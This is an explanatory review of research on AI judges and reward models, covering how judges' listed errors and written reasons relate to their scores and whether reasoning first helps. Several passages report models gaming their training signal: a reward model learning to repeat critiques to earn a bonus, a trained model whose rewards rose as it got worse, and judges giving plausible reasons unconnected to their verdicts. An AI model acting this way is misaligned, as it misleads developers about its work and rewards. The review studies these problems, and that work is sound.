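- Severity numbers. They raised or lowered the severities by one or two points.
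- Wording. A language model rewrote the explanations to sound one or two steps more or less serious.
- Both of these together.
- Removing errors from the list.
- Adding errors. They picked a random passage and a random severity, and a language model wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the passage.
- Adding a critical error. This entry covered the whole text, had a severity of 5 and claimed that the error "completely compromises the quality of this text".

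Gemma lowered its score for Agueda's story to "Poor" when the numbers and wording both became one step more severe. It gave the same score when they became two steps more severe, and when the critical error was added to the original list.

### How much the scores moved

The table shows the percentage of scores that changed. Each cell gives the figures for Nemotron, Gemma and Qwen, in that order.

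| Edit | HANNA stories | SummEval summaries | QAGS summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers up by 2 | 22, 49, 57 | 28, 68, 51 | 21, 60, 28 |
| Wording harsher by 2 steps | 20, 19, 19 | 44, 60, 33 | 29, 23, 8 |
| Both, harsher | 26, 55, 75 | 61, 79, 68 | 44, 59, 36 |
| Severity numbers down by 2 | 35, 29, 21 | 22, 48, 31 | 21, 28, 42 |
| Wording milder by 2 steps | 59, 34, 56 | 39, 47, 40 | 29, 32, 19 |
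| Both, milder | 93, 65, 83 | 56, 86, 55 | 43, 56, 54 |
| Critical error added | 19, 22, 44 | 66, 71, 50 | 51, 47, 24 |

The lists clearly had some influence. When their numbers and wording both became two steps harsher, most scores changed in six of the nine combinations of judge and collection. Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that a user would usually be wrong to think that more severe errors would have lowered a text's score. That is true of small edits, since a one-point change to the numbers changed only 12% to 34% of scores.

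They also report that when an edit makes errors milder, judges respond more to the wording of an explanation than to its severity number. The wording changed more scores than the number did in 15 of 18 such comparisons. When the edit made errors harsher, the wording had the larger effect in only 7 of 18, and five of those were Nemotron's.

Removing all but one of the errors changed only 32% to 37% of Nemotron's scores for factual consistency on SummEval. Results elsewhere varied much more. Removing two errors changed 7% of Nemotron's story scores and 80% of Gemma's scores on QAGS.

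Some scores moved in the wrong direction. Removing errors lowered the score in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some judges and qualities. Terentowicz and colleagues add that this often happened to texts that already had the lowest score, which can't be right as written because those scores could not fall any further. In the SummEval case, making every error one step milder lowered about 10% of the top scores, but making the errors even milder brought those scores back up.

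They were also surprised that 74% of the summaries with a 4 stayed below 5 when every error became two steps milder, but this result seems reasonable because the errors were still on the list and the published prompt describes an "Excellent" text as perfect. It is stranger that some summaries had a top score despite having listed errors, and that over 90% of them kept it when the errors became more severe.

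### Floors, rounding and chance

A score at the bottom of the scale can't fall any further, which may explain much of why the critical error left 81% of Nemotron's story scores unchanged. Making the numbers and wording two steps milder changed 93% of Nemotron's story scores, while making them two steps harsher changed only 26%, as expected if most of the stories were already at or near the bottom. This limit explains Gemma's results less well. Harsher numbers and wording changed 55% of its story scores, but the critical error changed only 22%, so many scores that could have fallen didn't.

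Rounding also hides small effects. Suppose a judge's impression of a text can fall between scores, at 3.4 for example, and is rounded to one of the five scores. If impressions are spread evenly, an edit that lowers every impression by 0.3 will change only about 30% of the scores. A low percentage of changed scores may therefore mean that the list has a weak influence on every score, rather than no influence on most of them.

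Chance has the opposite effect, since a judge may change its score when nobody has edited anything. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, at a setting that allows some randomness. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. Those judges started afresh each time, and scores probably vary less when the list of errors is fixed. But Terentowicz and colleagues don't report asking for the score again with the original list as a control, so some of the smaller changes in their results, such as the 12%, could be mostly due to chance.

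### When a judge is right to ignore the list

A more basic objection is that the added errors are false, and the judge can still read the text. If an experimenter adds an error to a good story's list, calling the story completely compromised, a judge that keeps its score at "Good" has scored the story correctly. The list no longer matches the basis of the score, but only because of the false entry. The judge might still rely on the errors it finds itself. The results for added errors, including the critical one, are therefore weak evidence of how judges use their own lists.

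The objection also applies to most removed errors. If someone deletes the complaint about "May" from the swimming-pool judge's list, the summary still gives the wrong month, and the judge can take off a point for it. A careful reader would raise the score only if the deleted error was invented, and Terentowicz and colleagues didn't separate real errors from invented ones.

Rewording should avoid the objection, because it is meant to keep the same error and change only how serious it sounds. The published examples show that it didn't always do this. Gemma's original explanation was that a sentence about a pot on the fire "lacks clarity and smooth transition". The harsher version described the sentence as factually inconsistent with "the original text", although the story was the original text. The rewriting prompt probably caused this, since its examples of severe errors came from factual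 checks of news summaries. For another story, in which American ships reach England in 1840, a milder version of one complaint mentions an "alien civilization". A judge could reasonably disregard explanations like these.

Changing the severity numbers by one point avoids the problem best. Nothing in Agueda's story settles whether an abrupt question deserves a 3 or a 4, so the judge can't reject the new number by checking the text. A two-point change avoids it less well, because it can turn a trivial slip into a serious fault. The objection also doesn't apply to the scores that fell after an error was removed, since neither the text nor the shorter list gives a reason for a lower score.

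These findings are the best evidence that the scores don't properly follow the lists of errors. They are also small effects, or small shares of the results, so they are where a control for chance would have helped most. The experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that these judges gave little weight to the severity numbers they had written themselves.

Another way to look for a mismatch is to check whether the judge's unaltered explanation supports its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had a larger model do this for two judges that assessed answers to medical and scientific questions. In seven of eight settings, true-or-false verdicts fitted their explanations better than ratings from 0 to 10 did. This may be because an explanation can clearly support "false" without showing whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 6.

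Explanations written after the verdict also matched it better than explanations written before it, again in seven of eight settings. Because the judge had already decided, the closer match doesn't show that it used those reasons to reach its verdict.

### Picking a score or adding up penalties

A judge that gives its list little weight is protected from its own inventions, but its explanation is then a poor account of the score. A simple model shows how the two are connected. Let d be the score the judge would give from the text alone, c the score that its listed penalties add up to, and w the weight it gives the list, from 0 to 1. Its score is then

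s = (1 − w)d + wc

Suppose the swimming-pool judge would give a 4 from the text alone, which is correct, but its list also has the invented 5-to-4 vote, so the penalties add up to a 3. The score is too low by

d − s = w(d − c)

and the list misstates the score by

s − c = (1 − w)(d − c)

These two errors always add up to d − c, which is one point here. With a weight of 0.25 the judge gives 3.75, so the invented vote lowers the summary's score by a quarter of a point, and that score is three quarters of a point away from the one the list implies. If a formula adds up the penalties, as in TIGERScore, w is 1, so the score matches the list and the summary loses the whole point. Real judges may not combine the two so neatly, but any judge that discounts a false entry in its list must give a score that doesn't match the list.

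Giving the list little weight makes the score less accurate when the list is right and the judge's first impression is wrong. For example, the judge might have missed the wrong month and given a 5 if it hadn't written the list. If it notices the error while writing the list but gives the list little weight, the score will still be too high.

Terentowicz and colleagues say that TIGERScore's full faithfulness to the score comes with lower correlations with human judgements. They give no figures, but earlier results from Kartáč and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later paper, seem to support the claim. On QAGS, TIGERScore had an average Spearman's ρ of 0.50, while five judges that picked their own scores had 0.61 to 0.66.

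However, those five judges had between 27 and 123 billion parameters and were newer than TIGERScore, which has at most 13 billion. Llama 3.1 8B is closer in size, and it reached only 0.24 when it picked its own scores. After Kartáč and colleagues trained it on the larger judges' evaluations, it reached 0.65. Size and training evidently make a large difference, so comparing the five judges with TIGERScore can't show how much adding up the penalties worsens the scores.

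A fairer comparison uses the same model for both scoring methods. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, QwQ 32B marked the errors in translations for three language pairs. When a formula computed the scores by adding up penalties for those errors, average agreement with human rankings was 68.3%. When QwQ chose the scores itself after marking errors under a slightly different scheme, agreement was 68.1%, and the extra step required much more computation. This is one model on one task, but the results give no sign that adding up penalties reduces agreement.

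The same researchers also gave the reasoning models' error lists to another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, and had it pick the scores. It agreed with people about as closely as when it scored the translations without the lists, which is consistent with the lists having little influence on it.

Scores computed from a judge's list of errors can also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Almaghout and colleagues found this for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese–English translations, although agreement was low in both cases. On English–German translations, the human annotators agreed with each other more than with Gemini's scores. TIGERScore's lower correlations are therefore probably due more to the model than to adding up the errors.

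The locked notes that Tapwal and colleagues proposed fall between the two designs, because the judge picks its scores from the notes and a formula then combines the scores. This should give the notes more weight than they have in an ordinary judge, but also more weight to any invented fault that the judge has locked in.

### Naming the mistake and still scoring too high

Sometimes a judge finds the right error but deducts too few points for it. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Experts had scored each answer with a marking scheme that gives points for each correct step. Four judges scored the same answers using the problem and the scheme.

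The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the judge's score and the expert's), the share of identical scores, and the share that were off by at least two points. The last column repeats the third measure for 224 solutions that language models wrote for the same problems and that experts also scored.

| Grader | Mean squared error | Same score as the expert | Off by 2 or more | Off by 2 or more, AI-written solutions |
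|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Second human grader | 0.18 | 82.0% | 0% | |

The second human grader scored only 50 of the students' answers, but the gap is far too large for an unclear marking scheme to explain. Newer models have since replaced these judges.

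Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When the researchers had a model rewrite 72 badly misjudged answers in a textbook style without changing the mathematics, the scores for 64 were still off by at least two points.

The researchers then examined the 64 answers that Gemini had misjudged by two points or more. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise an error. The other disagreements involved gaps in the logic (20 answers) or missing steps and poor presentation (18 answers).

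In two of the four cases described in detail, Gemini named the student's main mistake. One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and rewrote 2 sin x cos x as 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini called this mistake a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, explaining that the later steps were sound if one accepted the wrong function. The expert gave it 2. In the other case, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and then added up a series incorrectly. Gemini noted both problems and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

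In the other two cases, Gemini mainly gave credit for work the student hadn't written down. All four cases were large disagreements in which Gemini was too generous, so they don't show how often a judge finds an error but underrates how serious it is.

*RealMath-Eval* describes its method as reasoning first and scoring second, but the published prompt asks for the score and then a brief explanation. Unless Gemini had already found the mistakes in its hidden thinking, the explanation came too late to affect the score. But asking for the reasons first didn't help. When the prompt required Gemini to check every step before scoring, the share of scores off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%, or about 14 more answers.

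Gemini's scores in these two cases follow from its stated reasons. It explained why it gave credit for work after the trigonometry mistake, so the score reflects a lenient marking policy that it stated openly, not the kind of mismatch that Terentowicz and colleagues were looking for. Adding up the penalties wouldn't have corrected the score for the sequence problem, because Gemini took off one point for the incomplete proof and three for the sum, and 14 minus 4 is the 10 it gave.

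## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons in reward models

A judge can also reach the right verdict and give poor reasons for it. This matters most when the judge is a reward model, whose verdicts train another model. That model writes several responses to a request, the reward model scores or compares them, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and puts its advice in bullet points, while the other mentions the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is the bullet points. If that is the real reason, a model trained on many such verdicts could learn to use bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

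Older reward models output only a number. Generative reward models write their reasons and then a verdict, but developers usually train them on the verdict alone, with a reward of 1 if it matches a human's and 0 if it doesn't. A program can check for a match instantly, and most preference datasets record only which response people preferred. Written reasons cost more to collect and are harder to grade.

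With only two options, a right verdict is weak evidence of a sound reason. Suppose a reward model finds a sound reason for a share p of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and a guess is right with probability g. The share of its right verdicts that have no sound reason behind them is

(1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g)

Suppose a reward model reaches the right verdict by sound reasoning in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. If each guess has a 50% chance of being right, 25% of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. If each guess had only a 1% chance, as it might on a mathematics problem, the share would be below 1%. Training that checks only the verdict rewards lucky guesses as much as sound reasoning.

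### Matching reasons one to one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how many of the reasons people gave for a verdict also appear in a model's explanation. They call this rationale consistency.

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a collection in which annotators compared pairs of responses and commented on them. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons and had GPT-5 split the comments into single points, dropping vague remarks and duplicates. Each comparison kept three to seven points. The model under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and then gives its verdict. Another model scores how well each of its reasons matches each human one, from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is

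RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / |Hₖ|

where N is the number of comparisons, |Hₖ| is the number of human reasons for comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total of match scores when each reason on either list is used at most once. The one-to-one rule stops a model from covering several human reasons with a single broad one.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for "Tips", with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". People preferred response B, and their comments came down to four points:

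- Response A never names Tips.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Its advertisements exceed 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B labels its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates the advertisements more clearly. None of these reasons is on the human list, so o3-mini scores 0 out of 4. The larger model, o3, noted that A was too long and never named Tips, and that B left out playing in advance. It scores 3 out of 4.

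Three of A's four advertisements do exceed 100 characters. But "count limit 100" could also mean words, and A has only about 65 words, so one of the annotators' own reasons depends on how they read the request.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, which agreed with the human verdicts roughly 76% to 82% of the time. The best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Although o3-mini agreed with the human verdicts about as often as o3, its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The models ranked in a similar order on 207 creative writing comparisons with different annotators (Spearman's ρ was 0.85). Changing the model that did the matching hardly affected the scores, but two matchers can agree with each other without matching reasons as a person would.

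The 0.4 is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how a person would score. Each human list pools the comments of several annotators, and one annotator may not mention everything on it. In one published case, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The pooled list has three points against the first response: it makes an unsupported claim, doesn't directly deny the hypnosis, and includes an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. One annotator's published comment includes only the first point, so it would score one third. Another annotator's includes the first and third, so it would score two thirds.

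Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training to protect different goals of its own. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini had such a plan or meant to mislead anyone. Lai and colleagues' term for much the same thing, "spurious correctness", doesn't imply intent.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

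Wang and colleagues then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the reward

R = R(reasons) × R(verdict)

The first factor scores the model's list of reasons, and the second is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate the first, the program goes down the list and, at each reason that matches a human one, computes the share of reasons so far that have matched. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose the verdict is right and there are four human reasons. If the model's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the third and fourth match instead, it is (1/3 + 1/2) / 4, or 0.21. Human-like reasons therefore raise the reward more when they are near the top of the list, and an invented reason after the last match does not lower it.

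The two factors are multiplied, so the result is zero when the verdict is wrong, however good its reasons are, and also when the verdict is right but has no human reason behind it.

The table compares this method with training on the verdict alone. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model picks the better response. The figures for both benchmarks are from the larger model.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
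|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench | | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, JudgeBench | | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons less like human ones. Adding a reward for reasons raised consistency to 37%, from 25% in the untrained model, but some rise was expected because the test used the same collection as the training and a similar measure. On creative writing, adding the reward did little more than prevent the decline caused by training on verdicts alone.

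Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 label each reason for common flaws. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% after training on verdicts alone, and fell to less than 0.1% when training scored the reasons as well. The human lists may have caused part of this drop because they keep only faults, so a model rewarded for matching them gains little from praise.

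They also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. With 80% of the weight on reasons, average accuracy on the two benchmarks was slightly higher, at 85.5% compared with 84.6% under multiplication. But the model's reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9%. When the rewards are added, a model can earn credit for listing human-like reasons even if it chooses its verdict in some other way.

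Wang and colleagues also examined whether a reward model with better reasons produces a better language model. They trained a language model with each version of the reward model and tested the results on Arena Hard v2. The language model trained with the version rewarded for its reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only version. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

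Lai and colleagues compared two existing reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that picked the right response about equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%). When they picked correctly, their reasons were unsound in 40% and 59% of cases, respectively. A model trained with Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B's got worse even as its rewards kept rising. Across the reward models they compared, the performance of the trained models correlated at 0.95 with the share of verdicts that had both the right choice and sound reasons, but at only 0.37 with the share that had the right choice, whatever the reasons. The comparison seems to include only seven reward models, which also differed in other ways, so it can't show that sounder reasons caused the better performance.

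### Correct preferences with flawed critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct preference comes with flawed written reasons. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, the figure was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of the open reward model RM-R1.

These are shares of the correct preferences, not of all preferences:

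P(flawed critique | correct preference)

Gemini chose correctly in about 82% of the comparisons. In about 21% of all comparisons, it chose correctly but gave a flawed critique.

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the decisive arguments in the model's critique and the human one, then calculated an F1 score (precision and recall combined) for how well they matched. A critique was labelled "flawed" if it scored 0.5 or less. This test is strict because when the human critique names a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side. If a model finds the error and adds two other decisive arguments, only one of its three arguments matches, so it scores exactly 0.5 and fails even if all three are true.

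Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared this method with their own judgements of 49 critiques, and it matched 45 of them. When they simply asked Gemini whether each critique was correct, its answers matched theirs on 36. The sample is small, and Gemini graded its own critiques along with the others.

Other choices of reference and grader give quite different figures. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge the human comments on HelpSteer3 into one reference explanation and then check models' reasons against it. By that test, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, less than half the other figure. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references and did the grading, had the lowest rate at 5.6%.

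On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, correct answers hardly ever came with flawed reasoning. Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of guessing a mathematical answer. If a reward model guesses whenever it lacks a sound reason, its lucky guesses should be about as common as its wrong verdicts. The expected share of flawed critiques among its correct preferences is then (1 − a) / a, where a is its accuracy. This formula gives 22% for Gemini, 24% for Claude and 54% for the small RM-R1, while the measured shares were 26%, 34% and 44%. Guessing could therefore explain much of the problem, although it doesn't explain the differences between models very well.

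The two tests also used different standards. For mathematics, Gemini checked whether the reasoning was valid, with a worked solution for comparison. For preferences, it checked whether the critique made the same points as people had. A valid but unusual argument could therefore pass the mathematics test but would fail the preference test. The low rate may not hold for harder mathematics, since Arcuschin and colleagues found illogical shortcuts behind some correct answers to Putnam problems.

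Zongqi Wang and colleagues also trained reward models with a bonus for critiques that passed their test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (They report 64.8%, but the seven published scores average 63.4%.) When the bonus depended only on how many human arguments the model found, the model learned to write too many critiques. After they based the bonus on F1 instead, the model eventually learned to repeat the same critique, so they told the grader to check for repetition first.

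Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later compared both teams' methods in *EnGRICH* and found little benefit from either. They trained two small models in several ways and averaged their accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Critique similarity | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

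The comparison put rationale consistency at a disadvantage, because the method could use only examples with human critiques, and just 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples had them. It came close to verdict-only training with a fifth of the examples, which is a fairly good result. Critique similarity did not have this disadvantage, because Zongqi Wang and colleagues had designed it to estimate the quality of critiques when there is no human critique.

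Li and colleagues' own method did better. It trains a second model on the human critiques to write a checklist for each new comparison, then rewards the reward model for covering the checklist's points correctly. Without that reward, the share of Gemma's correct preferences that came with flawed critiques rose from 17% to 26%. The gains suggest that human critiques can help if a method uses more of their detail.

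### Human reasons as a standard

Matching human reasons is different from being faithful. If o3-mini really chose response B because of the label "Under 100 Characters", its explanation was faithful but scored zero. A model that had learned which reasons people tend to give could score 100% while basing its verdict on something else. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only the written text, not the calculations behind it, so it can score a plausible explanation above a faithful one. A program that matches reasons has the same limitation.

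To test whether the label influenced o3-mini, an experimenter could delete it and see whether the model still preferred B. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's reasoning affects its final answer, and finds that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affects them, even when accuracy improves. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer would train for faithfulness more directly than training the model to match human reasons does.

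A low rationale consistency score doesn't show that a model invented anything, either. Both reasons here score zero, but B does have the label that o3-mini mentioned. The complaint that A doesn't separate its advertisements clearly is more doubtful, because A numbers them.

A match can also be false. In one of Binghai Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to stop a programming tool called futurize from adding certain lines. One reason on the human list is that an option suggested in response A is incorrect or doesn't exist. The model trained on reasons wrote that the option exists but switches off a different kind of line, and the matcher counted this as agreement. If the option doesn't exist, the model got credit for making up what it does. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the reasons are valid and support the verdict, without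 comparing them to a human explanation. Their method can at least give credit for a sound reason that no annotator mentioned.

People's stated reasons may also be incomplete or wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped their choice for the other response. Some participants didn't notice and defended the response they had rejected, so their explanations can't have been the reasons for their original choice. Others didn't report the swap either, but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations still contained some information about why they had made it.

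## Whether writing reasons first brings scores closer to human ones

Most AI judges write their reasons before the score. Developers adopted this order partly because early experiments found that explanations brought a judge's scores closer to people's. Later experiments have found that explanations can move scores either closer to people's or further away.

In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues had a model turn a criterion such as coherence into a list of steps for checking it. The judge then received the list and returned only a number. With GPT-4 as the judge, the steps brought scores slightly closer to human ratings of summaries. But the steps were general instructions and contained no reasoning about any particular summary.

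Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that including evaluation steps in the prompt didn't always bring ratings closer to human ones. ChatGPT's ratings did correlate better with human ones when it was asked for an explanation than when it could give only a number, whether it analysed the text first or gave its rating first. When the rating came first, the explanation couldn't have affected it, so the gain must have come from the different prompt.

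The advice to ask for reasons spread anyway. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026), for example, calls careful prompting, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, essential for human-level reliability. But Chehbouni and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that none of the four studies they cite for this benefit had tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some didn't evaluate the explanations at all, and others looked only at qualities such as coherence or stability.

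### The probabilities behind a score

Just before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Most programs keep only one score, usually the most likely. They could instead take the average, weighting each score s by its probability p(s):

average = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a judge scores two summaries of the swimming-pool article from 1 to 5. One summary is correct and the other gives the wrong month. The probabilities below are invented.

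| Summary | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no reasons written | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.30 |
| Wrong month, no reasons written | 45% | 50% | 5% | 4 | 3.60 |
| Correct, after reasons | 1% | 96% | 3% | 4 | 4.02 |
| Wrong month, after reasons that miss it | 2% | 97% | 1% | 4 | 3.99 |

The most likely score is always 4, so a program that keeps only that score gives the summaries equal scores. When the judge writes no reasons, the correct summary's average score is still 0.7 points higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that very different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score.

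In the last row, the judge has written a few sentences praising the summary without mentioning the month. It is then almost certain to give a 4, and the averages are now nearly equal. Reasoning could also have helped. If the judge had written that "May" contradicts the article, most of the probability might have moved to 3, and either method would have ranked the summaries correctly.

If the judge wrote many different chains of thought about the same summary, the total spread of its scores would have two parts:

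Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r])

Here r is the written reasoning. The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written its reasons, and the second comes from differences between one set of reasons and another. A single run can't show the second part, so a judge that detects the wrong month only half the time can look certain in every run.

### Dropping a short explanation

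Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges with and without a short explanation before the score. They used RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses, each with the better one labeled. In one setting, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9. It got a point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. In another, it read both responses and chose one.

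The table gives accuracy with the explanation, then without it. The last column uses the judge's average preference over both orders of the responses.

| Judge | Separate scores, most likely | Separate scores, average | Choosing between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
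| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

When the four judges scored responses separately, dropping the explanation raised their mean accuracy by 6.5 points using the average score and by 1.4 points using the most likely score. Nearly all of this gain came from the three small models. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with the average score and lost 1.1 with the most likely one. The mean gains were similar, at 5.8 and 0.8 points, on 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons in which the human raters were unanimous.

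Ties explain most of the average score's advantage over the most likely score. Without explanations, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and each tie earned half credit. On those same pairs, its average scores favoured the better response 69% of the time.

Explanations did concentrate the probabilities. With an explanation, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for a single response fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3, and Llama's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the small models' losses in accuracy to this narrowing, but it can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o's spread shrank more than Llama's and its accuracy hardly changed.

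The small models may have written poor explanations. Part of their loss may also have come from the scoring program, which recorded a score of 1 if it found no readable rating after an explanation. This problem was much less likely without explanations, because the researchers then forced the small models to begin with the rating.

Dropping the explanation had the opposite effect when the small models chose between two responses. Prometheus fell by 21 points, to about the level of guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than losing information from the probabilities hurts. GPT-4o did slightly better without the explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that, on its harder comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B also gave much less consistent verdicts without an explanation,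 while strong ones such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

### Switching on long reasoning

Many newer models can either reason at length or answer quickly, so researchers can compare the two modes within one model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did so in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen3 models to choose between RewardBench responses. Long reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on average. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons (60% to 79%) and from mathematics and code (77% to 96%).

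On safety questions, this model was more accurate with a written rubric and no long reasoning (95%) than with long reasoning and no rubric (88%). Jayarao and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 48% to 44%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models on three collections of paired responses. Long reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70% to 78% for the smallest model and from 82% to 88% for the largest, and used roughly 6 to 19 times as much text. The clearest gains were in mathematics and coding. Gains on safety and general knowledge were small, and some results there got worse.

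One of their examples shows how this can happen. A mathematics question asked how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because the range contains seven multiples of 7, and one of them, 49, counts twice. Without long reasoning, the judge preferred a response that miscounted the 49, and gave that response's more detailed explanation as the reason. With long reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.

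The other question was about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork. The judge chose correctly without long reasoning. With long reasoning, it faulted the better response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is preferable to a 256 Hz one, and it chose the other response. Wenbo Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning can introduce irrelevant considerations, which would make this criticism irrelevant. But the judge also mistakenly judged that the response had picked the wrong option, and that may have decided the verdict.

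### Free and structured reasoning in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 comparison, tested five models on two sets of human-graded competition solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. When the models reasoned freely before grading, their grades often became less consistent, and their performance didn't change significantly. When the prompt set out how they should reason, their grades often agreed better with human grades than when they didn't reason. The pattern was strongest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

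Letting the judge reason freely before it gives a score is a common default. Under the standard prompt for IMO-GradingBench, printed in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the judge writes out its analysis and then chooses one of four grades, from incorrect to correct.

The most dependable method in *Rethinking LLM Judges* was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer. Its correlation with human grades ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three of them. Giving a judge the right information may therefore matter as much as how it reasons.

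More structure doesn't always make grading more accurate. In tests by the research organisation RAND, using a single rubric reduced average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but splitting the grading into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods.

The best method may also depend on the problem. *Mixture of Graders* tried 13 grading methods on the same two collections, the first with 1,000 annotated solutions to 500 problems. For 76% of problems, the best method was not the one that was best overall. But chance alone could produce a figure that high. If all 13 methods were equally good and differed only by chance, any one of them would fail to come first on 12 out of 13 problems, or 92%.

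Stronger evidence comes from a small program that chose a method after seeing only the problem and the reference answer. It reduced squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single method, so at least some of the differences between problems are real.

### Giving the score first

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used an AI judge to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts written by language models. The prompt they adapted asked for an explanation and then a score from 0 to 2. The scores agreed better with human ones when the judge gave the score first. The paper doesn't report the agreement for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

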